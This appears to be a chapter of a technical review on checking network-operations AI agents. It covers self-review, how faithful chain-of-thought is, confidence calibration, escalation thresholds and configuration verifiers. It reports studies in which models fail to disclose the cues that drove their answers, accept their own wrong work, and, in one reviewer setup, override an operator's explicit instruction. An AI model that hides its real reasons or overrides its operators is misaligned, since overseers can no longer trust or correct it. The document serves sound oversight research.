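Checking twice is not an easy way to reach such a figure. If two checks each pass 20% of wrong drafts and their errors are independent, together they pass 4%. If the second check fails on the same drafts as the first, the rate stays at 20%. The measurements below suggest that a model rereading its own work is closer to the second case.

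### How often models accept their own errors

Lu and colleagues ran their main study on nine benchmarks covering logic puzzles, mathematics, common sense and factual knowledge. They used 37 open models in all and based the central comparison on 21. Each model checked its own answers, answers from other models in its family, and answers from other families. Gains were smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from other families. More accurate models did not gain more from checking their own answers. They had higher false acceptance rates on those answers, but slightly lower rates on answers from other families.

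One reason may be that newer models already check as they work. A search for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" found them in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, both recent model families, but in 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families. If these phrases reflect real checking, another round mostly repeats what the model has already done. It is uncertain whether they do, as with written reasoning in general. Checkers also accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when the two models' solutions were more alike.

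*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) better isolates the effect of a model reviewing its own answers. Six small open models answered questions about scans and other medical images. Each model then reviewed wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without being told who had written them. The analysis adjusted for some reviewers being lenient with everyone and some models making errors that are easy to miss. Even so, each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own.

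A reviewer that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would accept about 70% of its own at 2.3 times the odds, and about 89% at 8.5 times the odds. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. The study's balanced accuracy figures imply that they accepted roughly 84% of their own right answers, so their approval was weak evidence that an answer was right.

Models probably misread the same image in the same way twice; favoritism is unlikely, since the prompts hid who wrote each answer. When Jin and colleagues hid a wrong answer and had the model solve the question again, it made the same error or a compatible one 79% of the time. Checking answers this way accepted even more wrong ones than a plain review did on all five datasets, because a repeated error looks like agreement.

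Repeated checking left most errors in place. The researchers ran a loop in which the model's verdict on its answer served as feedback for the next attempt. After five rounds, between 67% and 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had passed review. The loop corrected at most 6% of them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop must have introduced more errors than it corrected.

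A model can also miss an error that it is able to recognize. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) places identical errors either in the model's own output or in text from someone else. Models often fix the error in the outside text but leave it in their own, a pattern called the self-correction blind spot. In mathematics, the blind spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, according to the summary in Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*. Tsui found an average of 62.8% outside mathematics, on tasks such as logical deduction and keeping track of objects. Adding the word "Wait" after the model's answer reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were already able to correct many of these errors.

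This suggests an easy improvement for the route filter, although nobody in these studies tried it on a network. The software around the agent can present the draft to the model as a colleague's work for review. That may help the model detect the omission of router C, though not its misinterpretation of "le 32".

### Better agents make less visible mistakes

A stronger agent makes fewer errors, but its errors are harder to find. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers from a weak solver, Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from a strong one, Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-32B is from the same model family as the checker, so similarity may explain part of the drop, but the pattern held for nearly all checkers and in all three subject areas.

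Zhou and colleagues' explanation is that weak models contradict themselves or make visible slips, whereas strong models make an early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A weak network agent might write a line that the router cannot parse, while a strong one might add "le 32" and justify it with a sensible-sounding paragraph about leaving the customer room to split the block.

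An upgrade can therefore leave the accepted work no better. Suppose, again for illustration, that the old agent is right 80% of the time and the new one 90%, and that a checker accepts 95% of right drafts from either. If it rejects their wrong drafts at the two rates from the mathematics test, 92% of the old agent's accepted drafts would be right, compared with 91% of the new agent's. The upgrade would still be worth having, because more good drafts would be accepted. But an engineer who sees only accepted drafts would have slightly more reason to be careful than before.

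Checkers wrongly rejected right answers more often on hard problems, because they tend to work out their own solution for comparison and get it wrong. Zhou and colleagues found such a mistake in 39% of the wrongful rejections they examined on hard problems. The 95% in the table above therefore varies with difficulty, and a checker may reject good filters most often when the network is complicated.

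*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence in this group for frontier models. Mathematicians spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, mostly proofs, by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The same three models then graded the steps. Gemini caught a smaller share of its own errors than of the other models' errors, as the own-error studies would predict. But GPT-5 also caught a smaller share of Gemini's errors than of its own or Claude's. Claude marked most steps as correct, regardless of which model wrote them. So a different model is not automatically a better reviewer, and a weak model from another family can be worse than a strong model checking its own work.

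All three models date from 2025, so these studies do not measure how well the leading models of late 2026 catch their own errors. The newer models are much better at solving problems, but the results above are a reason not to assume that their ability to check themselves has improved as much.

### Tests on network tasks

None of the measurements so far comes from a network. The percentages probably do not apply to networks, since even among questions about images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks than on general ones. The causes are general enough that the direction of the effect may be the same in networks, but that has to be tested.

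The closest test is *Config But Verify! ReGeNet* (Zilberman, Krief and colleagues, 2026). The system takes a request in plain language, a picture of the network and the device configurations, and produces changed configurations. One agent writes the change, and another agent running on the same model reviews it. The reviewer can send the work back until it approves the change. In the paper's example, a user asks for three more workstations on a switch with no free ports. The first agent proposes plugging them into the department's router, and the reviewer asks for an additional switch instead.

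Across ten scenarios adapted from training material for network engineers, the gain from review was small. With GPT-4.1-mini, a model without built-in reasoning, review raised the average score by 0.99 points out of 100. With o4-mini, a reasoning model, the average score fell by 0.19 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that models which already check as they work gain little from another round of checking.

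The reviewer objected in about 20% of cases. Of those, a third improved with GPT-4.1-mini and 27% with o4-mini. Review helped most when the task was to edit an existing configuration, where 45% of the disputed cases improved with GPT-4.1-mini, compared with only 9% when the task was to add equipment to the network. The route filter resembles the editing tasks.

Review also made some results worse, by up to 4.8 points in one combination of scenario and model. In a few cases the system overrode the operator's instructions. One request specified a plain-text password, but the reviewed configuration contained a hashed one. Hashing is usually better practice, but the device no longer matched what the operator believed was on it. Zilberman and colleagues recommend that someone inspect the differences before such a configuration goes live.

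The test has limits. GPT-4o did the scoring, and although its scores agreed well with human ones, its inconsistency explained a quarter of the cases in which review seemed to do harm, which is a lot of noise around an effect of one point. The researchers also refined their prompts on the same ten scenarios they used for the test. Most importantly, they did not report how many wrong configurations the reviewer approved, so the false acceptance rate on network changes is unknown.

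Masood and Nofal provide some evidence on voting. Their system combines seven small models from different developers, weights each by its past accuracy and sends uncertain cases to GPT-5.5. On 500 questions about telecom knowledge, it scored 78.2%, compared with 78.0% for the best single model alone. At finding contradictions in a set of reachability requirements, it scored 98.6%, compared with 84.0% for the best single model.

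The difference is that a rule can check for contradictions but cannot check answers to the knowledge questions. The comparison slightly overstates the rule's advantage, because both tasks sent 16% of cases to GPT-5.5, which solves the contradiction task perfectly but gets only 84.2% on the knowledge questions. Larger models might also vote better than these, which have at most 8 billion parameters. Still, adding six more opinions to the best model's barely helped on the knowledge questions, where no outside check was available.

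### The case for self-checks

Despite these results, self-checking is still worthwhile, mainly because it is inexpensive. It takes one more model call and needs no emulated network, formal model or engineer. Even the poor checker in the first row of the table removes 80 of 200 bad drafts before anyone spends time on them. Zilberman and colleagues found that review let the cheaper model match the reasoning model, so review is a reasonable way to save money even if it adds little assurance.

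Checking is also often easier than solving. In the mathematics test by Pandit and colleagues, nearly every model judged its own steps correctly more often than it produced correct ones. A model that approved every step would agree with the human graders only as often as its steps were right, so a higher score means that the model caught real errors. More thinking time also improved checking. The open model gpt-oss-120B rose from 61 to 75 on a 100-point scale when the researchers raised its reasoning effort from low to high. For a smaller model in the same family, a majority vote over many quick judgments did not produce a similar improvement.

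Something similar holds for facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. After further training on other material, they lost the ability to produce it sooner than the ability to confirm it. An agent may therefore recognize the right command in a draft even when it cannot recall it.

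But the same experiment exposed a weakness that matters for networks, where facts change. When the researchers replaced an old answer with a new one in the training material, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed both. Davidson and colleagues point out that real updates rarely come with a statement that the old information is false. If a router vendor changes a default setting in a new software release, a model that has learned both defaults may approve a configuration written for either.

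Lu and colleagues found that self-checking brought larger gains on mathematics and logic than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. Given the syntax, a model can use logic to check whether a filter line permits a certain prefix, but it can't work out whether the customer holds 203.0.113.0/24, which is a factual question.

The form of the question matters too. Jin and colleagues improved their reviewers by breaking the check into parts. The model answers again without seeing its earlier answer, then states the smallest visible difference that would decide between the two answers. A new session looks for that feature without seeing either answer, and a final step compares that session's observation with both. False acceptance fell to an average of 40% across all models and datasets, compared with 59% for the best competing method. In the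 five-round loop, accuracy stayed level instead of falling.

Four in ten wrong answers still got through, so this method does not justify letting an agent act unsupervised. It is still easy to apply to network operations. Asking the model "Is this filter correct?" can lead it to repeat its earlier reasoning. It is better to ask "Does this line permit 203.0.113.0/25?", because that question has a definite answer that settles the matter, and better still to have a program compute the answer.

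### When to use a self-check

For a read-only assistant, a self-check may be the only check worth running, since the assistant's errors mostly waste time. During diagnosis, a self-check can prompt the agent to look for evidence against its leading explanation. For an agent that can write to routers, the self-check belongs between drafting and the gate, where it can reject a draft, prompt a revision or send the case to an engineer. A mistaken rejection uses up one of the route-filter agent's three drafts.

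One round of review is usually enough, or two if the first finds something. The reviewer should preferably be a strong model from another family, and it should get the raw configurations and tables instead of the agent's summary. If the reviewer changes the draft, the software should compare the result with the operator's intent again, because of cases like the hashed password. The reviewer's verdict goes into the evidence trace as advisory, the class Bilal and colleagues give to runbooks and tickets.

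An operator who wants to rely on the check for anything more has to measure it on the agent's own wrong drafts, confirmed as wrong by an independent check or a person. The own-error results and the blind spot both suggest that testing with faulty filters written by engineers would make the self-check look better than it is. If the agent is right 95% of the time, it takes about 2,000 drafts to collect 100 wrong ones. If the checker passes 20 of those 100, the true false acceptance rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 13% and 29%. The measurement has to be repeated whenever the drafting or checking model changes.

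A favorable self-check should never be enough to let a change through the gate. It also should not replace missing required evidence, lower a change's risk rating, widen the agent's authority scope, or serve as proof afterwards that the change worked. For each of these decisions, the operator needs information that the agent's reasoning may lack or have wrong. For example, repeatedly rereading the draft will not reveal that another team has started replacing router C.

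## Using the agent's written reasoning and stated confidence as evidence

Along with a draft filter, a network agent usually writes out its reasoning and often states its confidence as a number, such as 95%. An engineer deciding whether to approve the filter will naturally look at both. What the engineer may infer from the reasoning depends on whether they are asking if it is true, sound, or faithful.

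### True, sound and faithful

The reasoning is true if its statements match the network. For example, router C's configuration shows whether the statement "Router C has no filter on its session with the provider" is true, regardless of what else the agent wrote.

An agent's written reasoning is sound if its conclusion follows from its statements. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) describes a case from Wi-Fi troubleshooting at Cisco in which the conclusion did not follow. A device tried to look up a website's address over an encrypted connection, got no reply, tried again without encryption and succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the right packets but concluded that the lookup had failed.

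An agent's written reasoning is faithful if it reports what determined the action. Suppose a senior engineer's comment on the ticket reads "we normally end these with le 32", and the agent adds "le 32" because of it. If the agent writes only that it is leaving the customer room to split the block, its reasoning is unfaithful. A reader would then expect the agent to leave out "le 32" for a customer who never splits a block, but the agent follows whatever the comment suggests.

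An agent's written reasoning can be faithful but wrong, as when the agent misreads a table and accurately reports its thinking. The agent's decision can also differ from the one its reasoning supports. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) finds that small language models diagnosing incidents often choose a root cause that departs from their own analysis. An engineer persuaded by such an analysis might approve a conclusion that the analysis doesn't support.

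### Planting a cue

Researchers usually can't observe directly what caused a model's answer, so they plant a cause and see whether the reasoning mentions it. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a cue that points to an option the model didn't choose. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the cue is a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor favors that option. Researchers count only the cases where the model switches to the suggested option, because the cue probably caused the switch. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) passes the reasoning only if it acknowledges that the cue affected the answer. Mentioning the cue is not enough.

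In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues, cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), early reasoning models acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models from several families and reports much higher rates, 69.7% according to one automated judge and 82.6% according to another. The gap between the two studies does not measure progress, because they differ in more than the age of the models, though newer models may well disclose their reasons more often. The choice of judge alone changed the overall rate by 13 percentage points, and changed the rate by 43 points for cues that test whether a model tells users what they want to hear.

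In *Lie to Me*, models acknowledged hints more often in their internal reasoning than in the answer users see, so an operator should keep the full reasoning where the vendor supplies it. Network agents also get much of their information from tools, so a stray comment in a router's configuration could act as a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 15 models with cues in either the user's message or a tool's output and found that the location affects how often the reasoning states a decision to follow the cue. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, more reasoning effort raised this rate in every condition, but differences between conditions remained.

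*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An account that leaves out one influence is incomplete, but the steps it includes may still have shaped the answer. Other tests therefore alter the reasoning, for example by inserting an error and checking whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* uses this method and finds that the written reasoning's influence on the answer varies with task difficulty.

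If the agent names a ticket comment as the source of "le 32" in its reasoning, an engineer has good reason to stop and look. But an engineer who finds nothing suspicious in the reasoning has learned little about what drove the choice.

### The missing premise

Even faithful reasoning only helps if readers notice its flaws. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether readers do, using 400 moral scenarios, each with an image and a short description. GPT-4V wrote step-by-step arguments that ended in a verdict. The researchers left some arguments intact and planted one flaw in each of the others: a missing necessary step (an omission), a contradiction, or an invented detail (a hallucination). Each of 800 online workers read one argument and judged whether it contained a factual or logical error. Six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did the same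 task.

| Planted flaw | People who noticed | Detection by the six models | What it might look like for the route filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 39% | 30–68% | The agent never asks whether longer prefixes match |
| Contradiction | 69% | 70–94% | The agent writes that only the /24 may go out, then that the /25 halves may too |
| Hallucination | 66% | 50–88% | The agent cites a reading from router C that it never took |

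About 16% of people also reported an error in intact arguments, so the 39% for omissions overstates how often people detected them. Omissions barely reduced readers' agreement with the verdict, which averaged 4.0 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 for intact arguments. When the researchers repeated the question five times on a subset, the models caught every contradiction each time but missed 58% of the omissions in all five attempts.

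Park and colleagues' explanation is that a contradiction or an invented detail gives the reader something to point at, whereas an omission requires noticing what isn't there. Readers may also assume that a missing step was too obvious to write down. Here is how an omission could look in the agent's case for the faulty filter:

1. The customer register lists 203.0.113.0/24 as the customer's block.
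2. The filter line permits that block.
3. The router rejects whatever no line permits.
4. No line permits an address inside 10.0.0.0/8.
5. The filter therefore meets the operator's intent and both invariants.

The first four steps are true even if the line ends in "le 32". The fifth is false, because the agent never checked whether longer prefixes match the line or whether the routers' tables contain any. Checking each sentence against the network would not expose the mistake.

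Readers were also less critical when they had less reason to doubt the verdict. They noticed 31% of omissions when the verdict matched the benchmark's answer and 48% when it didn't. Confident wording had a similar effect. Across all arguments, 40.5% of readers reported an error when the text used words such as "definitely", compared with 47% for neutral wording, although their stated trust did not change. An operator could easily instruct the agent to leave such words out, but the study did not test whether this would help.

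Asking a more specific question helped the models much more. When asked generally to find errors, a model judge caught 31% of omissions. When given definitions of the three flaws, it caught 79%. It wrongly flagged 20% of intact arguments in both cases. When told specifically to look for a missing premise, it caught 90% of omissions but also flagged half of the intact arguments. For a routine change, an operator can be even more specific and list the necessary premises in advance. A route-filter agent would then have to state which longer prefixes its line matches. The list only covers premises that somebody thought of, and a written contract has the same limit.

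The percentages may not carry over to networks, because the readers were not engineers and were judging moral questions that no tool could settle. The results also don't show how engineers read explanations under a heavy workload. But the difficulty of noticing that something is missing seems likely to carry over, since the models had it as well as the people.

### What 90% confidence is worth

Stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the agent is right. Of all the diagnoses given 90% confidence, about 90% should be correct. An operator can check this by grouping past diagnoses by their stated confidence, as in this invented record:

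| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 150 | 75% |
| 70% | 60 | 39 | 65% |
| 50% | 40 | 20 | 50% |

This agent is overconfident when it reports high confidence, but its confidence scores are still useful because its diagnoses tend to be more accurate when the scores are higher. The operator can recalibrate the scores by reading "90%" as 75%. Recalibration can't help if the agent gives nearly every case the same score.

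Cisco tested PROBE, a system that Henry and colleagues built to diagnose Wi-Fi faults from recorded traffic. On 104 cases, 71% of the model's stated confidences were exactly 0.95. A follow-up paper, *Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (Henry, Pradhan and Choukir, 2026), reports that about 77% of diagnoses were right. When one correct and one incorrect diagnosis were picked at random, the correct one had the higher stated confidence 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than chance.

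PROBE also computes its own score without using the model's stated confidence. The score is based on whether the cited packets exist, whether repeated runs agree and whether a second model agrees. It did little better, reaching 0.60 on the same measure in the follow-up. One reason is that repeated runs often agreed on "no issue" for recordings with confirmed faults. PROBE was designed to accept diagnoses that scored at least 0.70 and send the rest to a person, but scores in the test ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, so it would have escalated every case.

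The follow-up tested six more signals based on how well the cited evidence fits together. Several seemed to predict correctness until the researchers accounted for the size of the recording. Larger recordings contain more evidence and are easier to diagnose, so the signals were mostly measuring size. The sample was too small to rule out a modest real effect, and the drafts came from a 2025 model. Still, an operator's confidence score could have the same problem if it has only been tested on a mixture of easy and hard cases.

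*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) gives an extreme example from a neighboring task, sending support tickets to the right team. In one setup, GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, reported 100% confidence on all 1,000 test tickets and got 45.9% of them right. Recalibration changed every score to 48%, which was close to the actual accuracy but didn't help in deciding which answers to trust.

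### When to escalate

Calibrated confidence lets an operator work out when the agent should hand a decision to a person. Let p be the probability that the agent's proposed action is right, W the cost of a wrong action, and D the cost of escalating, including the delay. If a correct action costs nothing, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. The agent should act only if this is less than D, which means

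p > 1 − D/W

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost when confidence is calibrated. If a wrong action costs four times as much as escalating, the threshold is 75%. Gupta's example uses a ratio of five, so the threshold is 80%. An operator who applied that threshold and took the table above at face value would let the agent act on 200 diagnoses. Fifty of them would be wrong, and those errors would cost as much as 250 escalations, so escalating all 200 diagnoses would cost less.

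For the route filter, suppose that escalation does 1 unit of harm and a bad filter does 100. The agent would need to be 99% sure to apply the filter without escalating. If automatic restoration reduces the harm from a bad filter to 10 units, the threshold falls to 90%. Delay can also lower the threshold. If the customer is already offline and waiting for an engineer does 30 units of harm, against 100 for a bad filter, the threshold is 70%. The formula assumes that the engineer makes no mistakes. If the engineer would make an equally harmful error 5% of the time, the threshold falls by another five percentage points.

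An overconfident model can act when its chance of being right is below the operator's threshold. If the threshold is 90% and the model overstates its chance by 15 points, it will act when its true chance is 75%. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations, and found overconfidence in 66% of the combinations of model and condition.

Leaving the decision to the model's own judgment is no safer. Across these tasks, GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than escalate once accuracy reached about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family, did so only at 91%. Instructions helped if the model also had time to reason. GPT-5-mini initially chose the lower-cost option 65% of the time, which rose to 87% after the researchers told it the costs and raised its reasoning effort. However, the prompts included an estimate of how accurate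 the prediction was likely to be, which a network agent often won't have.

Weak confidence signals can also make escalation pointless. With Gupta's 80% threshold and recalibrated confidence, seven of eight language-model setups sent every ticket to a person. By contrast, a simple statistical classifier trained on about 33,000 labeled tickets reduced wrong routings from 15.3% to 3.5% and total cost by 38%, using a threshold chosen on separate data. For recurring decisions with plenty of past examples, a small model trained on those examples may give an operator a more useful confidence estimate than the agent does.

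High thresholds need a lot of evidence. Showing an error rate of at most 1% takes about 300 error-free cases, by the same estimate used for the risk budget. Averaging losses also obscures rare disasters, so even an agent with well-calibrated confidence of 99.9% has to pass the gate.

### Claims that someone else can check

Each factual claim should point to a tool output that someone other than the agent can check, so that the reader doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of that output. PROBE applies this rule by requiring a packet number for every claim, and software confirms that the packet exists.

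*ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) describes an agent that diagnoses faults in Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many servers. The agent must cite numbered tool outputs, list the readings it could not get and write "Unknown" where evidence is missing. Software rejects a final report if the agent hasn't collected the minimum evidence for that type of alert, and lists what is missing. The agent identified the right root cause in all ten staged faults, though two diagnoses lacked some detail. Tool outputs fully supported the root-cause statement in seven cases and partly supported it in the other three.

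The model's stated confidence had varied between runs on the same fault, so ARGUS also replaces it with a label computed mainly from the share of tool calls that succeeded. Of the six engineers interviewed, two found the label useful, while three ignored it or thought it could mislead. One worried that a high rating early on would steer a team in the wrong direction. The label measures whether the agent collected evidence, so an agent that successfully queried the wrong systems could still receive "Very High". Several engineers suggested the sensible restriction that gaps in the evidence may lower the label but nothing may raise it above what the evidence supports.

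An agent can cite real outputs and still misdiagnose an incident, either because it draws the wrong conclusion from them or because it never looks where the cause lies. *Diviner* (2026) reports on an agent that investigates incidents in large-scale infrastructure. Its reports averaged 80% for how well evidence supported them, but it found the exact root cause in only 45% of cases. One engineer described an incident in which ARGUS correctly reported that a server could not fetch a piece of software. The underlying cause was a cleanup policy that had deleted the software, in a cloud system that ARGUS could not access. The report did not make clear that ARGUS had been unable to check that system.

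Which output the agent cites therefore matters as much as whether it cites one. Bilal and colleagues propose judging an evidence trace partly by whether its results are discriminative, meaning that they help distinguish between competing explanations. For the route filter, an output showing only that router A would announce the /24 is not discriminative, because the "le 32" line would produce the same output. The agent should have to cite the complete list of prefixes that A would announce. Provided that the agent cannot alter the stored copy, software can check that the list came from router A, is recent enough and contains what the agent claims.

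This also makes faithfulness less important for approving a single change. If independent outputs establish every necessary premise, the filter is acceptable even if the agent chose it because of a ticket comment. Faithfulness matters more when the operator wants to predict how the agent will handle the next ticket, or to find out after an incident why it went wrong. For those purposes, rerunning the case without the comment gives better evidence than the agent's explanation.

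## Checking a proposed change against rules before it is applied

A network verifier computes what a configuration would do, using code that people wrote and tested separately from the agent, so it doesn't repeat the agent's misreading of "le 32". That makes it well suited to checking the route filter before it is applied, as long as the operator knows what the verifier does and doesn't check.

### How a network verifier works

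In 2015, Fogel, Fung and colleagues introduced a verifier called Batfish in *A General Approach to Network Configuration Analysis*. Earlier tools took one of two approaches. Some searched configuration files for known kinds of mistake without working out where packets would go. Others analyzed the forwarding tables of a running network, which exposed a mistake only after it was live. Batfish works out from the configurations what the tables would become, so engineers can check a change before they apply it. It does this in four stages:

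1. It translates each router's configuration into a common form that doesn't depend on the manufacturer.
2. It simulates the routing protocols until the routes stop changing. For this it needs an "environment", meaning which links are up and what the neighboring networks announce.
3. It searches the resulting tables for a packet that breaks a stated property. Either no such packet exists, or the tool returns one as a counterexample, together with the router where the packet starts.
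4. It traces the counterexample through the model and lists the rules the packet met on the way, which helps an engineer find the faulty line.

The addresses, ports and protocol number in an ordinary packet header take up 104 bits, which allows about 2 × 10³¹ combinations, far too many to check one by one. Verifiers therefore work with sets of packets. *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool* (Brown, Fogel and colleagues, 2023) describes how Batfish now stores these sets as binary decision diagrams. Such a diagram starts from a tree of yes-or-no questions, one for each bit of the header, where every path ends in "in the set" or "not in the set". It merges identical branches and drops each question whose answer makes no difference. For example, the set of all packets addressed to 203.0.113.0/24 needs only 24 questions, one for each bit of the prefix.

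To check the invariant "no packet from the internet reaches the billing server", the verifier starts with the set of all packets from the internet. At each router, it computes which packets in the set the router would forward on each link, and passes them along. It repeats this until the sets stop changing. If the set that arrives at the billing server is empty, no packet can break the invariant in the verifier's model of the network. Otherwise, any packet in that set is a counterexample.

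A verifier can also find mistakes that have caused no trouble yet. Fogel and colleagues give an example from a real university network. A customer has two address blocks and two links to the operator, but the filter on one link omits a block. Everyone can still reach that block over the other link, so nobody notices. Batfish finds the mistake by recomputing the tables with that link down. When the researchers ran it on two university networks whose operators knew of no faults, it found many inconsistencies, and the operators confirmed that most were errors. An agent that leaves out router C creates the same kind of hidden fault, since the customer remains reachable through A and B.

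The other source of the method is VeriFlow, which Khurshid, Zou and colleagues (2013) built to check invariants in real time. Existing tools ran offline and took seconds to hours. An earlier workshop paper, also called *Veriflow*, describes it as a layer between the devices and a central controller that sends them their forwarding rules. This position matters as much as the speed, because an agent that works through the controller cannot skip the check if every rule has to pass through the layer.

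According to Brown and colleagues, many large enterprises used Batfish by 2023, and Oracle had built a service on it for analyzing cloud networks. It can now check networks of thousands of devices in minutes, and it covers firewalls, load balancers and virtual cloud networks as well as routers. This record is a good reason to apply changes only after they pass a verifier. But as Bilal and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that an agent can work successfully with that restriction.

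### Catching the "le 32" error

Suppose the agent drafts this line for A, B and C:

`ip prefix-list TO-PROVIDER permit 203.0.113.0/24 le 32`

The agent takes "le 32" to mean that the filter covers every address in the block, down to single addresses. When it reviews the draft, it reads the line the same way, concludes that the filter allows only the /24 to be advertised, and approves the change.

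The verifier treats the line as a set of prefixes. A prefix belongs to the set if it lies inside the block and has a length between 24 and 32. There is one such prefix of length 24, two of length 25, four of length 26, and so on up to 256 of length 32:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511

The operator wants only one of these prefixes. The verifier removes it from the set, finds that 510 remain, and returns 203.0.113.128/25, one that is also in the routers' tables. The agent did not expect the line to match this prefix. It deletes "le 32", which leaves only the /24 in the set.

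The agent could also have repaired the draft badly. Suppose it keeps "le 32" and adds a line that blocks 203.0.113.128/25. The verifier returns the other half, 203.0.113.0/25, and the agent blocks that too. The third draft still permits 508 unwanted prefixes, but the gate in the contract would pass it, because the gate computes what the routers would announce and their tables currently contain no other pieces of the block. If an engineer later splits the block into quarters, all four will leak.

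The contract therefore needs checks of both the filter and the announcements. The filter check shows that the filter permits only the /24, whatever the tables later contain, which protects both invariants. The announcement check shows that all three routers would send the /24, as the operator intends. The filter check can't show this, because even a correct filter has no useful effect if the agent applies it to incoming announcements.

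### Generating, verifying and repairing

Mondal, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *What do LLMs need to Synthesize Correct Router Configurations?*, connected GPT-4 to verifiers for two tasks. One was to translate a Cisco router configuration into the language of Juniper, another router maker. Batfish checked the syntax, and a tool called Campion compared the translation's behavior with the original's. A script turned each finding into a plain sentence, for example that the original accepts 1.2.3.0/25 and the translation rejects it. GPT-4 then tried again. The translation took about 20 automatic prompts and 2 from a person.

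The other job was to configure seven routers so that a customer and each of several internet providers could reach each other, but the providers could not reach one another through the network. It took 12 automatic prompts and 2 from a person. Both jobs ended with configurations that passed every check. The researchers could not call GPT-4 from a program, so they pasted in the prompts by hand and tested the idea rather than a working system. *Making Network Configuration Human Friendly* (2023) proposed a similar loop a few months later, and its prototype also used manual verification.

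One of GPT-4's mistakes was similar to the one in the route filter. The Cisco configuration contained "ge 24", which makes a line match longer prefixes too, and GPT-4 often dropped it in translation. After feedback about the difference, GPT-4 sometimes wrote a line that isn't valid on Juniper routers and needed more feedback to correct it.

Counterexamples didn't always help. GPT-4 had to block routes carrying any one of several labels, but wrote a rule that blocked only routes carrying all of them. Batfish produced a route that the rule would let through, but GPT-4 couldn't work out the repair from it, and a person had to explain. When the researchers stated the goal for the whole network and returned a counterexample packet, GPT-4 switched back and forth between wrong strategies. It did better with a separate goal for each router, because each error then pointed to a particular router and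 policy. Current models are much stronger, but giving specific feedback takes little effort. For the route filter, the feedback should name the router, the line and the leaked prefix.

*MeshAgent* (Zhou, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answers an engineer's request by writing code to analyze or alter a graph of the network. Each invariant, a rule the result must satisfy, is written both as a sentence in the model's prompt and as a short program that tests for it. The code runs in a sandbox. If it crashes or fails a test, the model gets the error and tries again, up to five times. The agent declines to answer if the result still fails, if its successive attempts disagree, or if it needed many repairs.

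The test used 240 requests about traffic analysis, data center planning and cloud resources, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2 and DeepSeek-V3. With 14 invariants, 98% of the answers the agent gave were right, compared with 85% without them. When refusals are counted as failures, the agent got 91% of all requests right with the invariants and 74% without them. Most of the loop's improvement came from the first round of repair, and later rounds added little.

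In a separate trial, 20 people, 15 of them interns, submitted 200 questions of their own. The agent correctly answered 85% of all the questions and 96% of those it did not decline. After the researchers added invariants based on the declined questions, it correctly answered 99% of the total. They appear to have measured this on the same 200 questions, so the agent would probably score lower on new ones.

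*Contract-based Agentic Intent Framework for Network Slicing in O-RAN* (Bimo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested the step before verification, in which a model turns an operator's request into a precise specification. Network slicing divides one mobile network into several virtual ones, each with its own performance targets. A typical request is to reduce a slice's download speed by 20% for five minutes. A small model extracts the details, a larger one checks them against the conversation and sends back any errors, and software writes the result into a fixed format. Another program then uses past measurements to check whether the network can reach the target.

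On 500 requests, this arrangement produced 1 wrong translation, compared with 16 when the larger model worked alone and sent its output straight to the network. Some of those 16 were valid in form but wrong in meaning, so a format check would have passed them. However, the reviewer that judges meaning is also a language model and can misread a request in the same way as the first model. The sample is also too small to show that the arrangement meets strict error limits. The paper's 95% confidence interval extends to an error rate of 1.1%, eleven times the one-in-a-thousand risk budget in the route-filter contract.

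Vijay and Ethiraj (2025), of the company NetoAI, propose a firmer check for 5G networks. It compares the agent's proposals with a graph of the real network and a set of fixed constraints, partly because models can refer to equipment that doesn't exist. *Intent-Driven Network Management with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Confucius, Meta's production system, which verifies workflows before they change the network. Confucius represents each workflow as a graph of steps with no loops, to help the agents plan.

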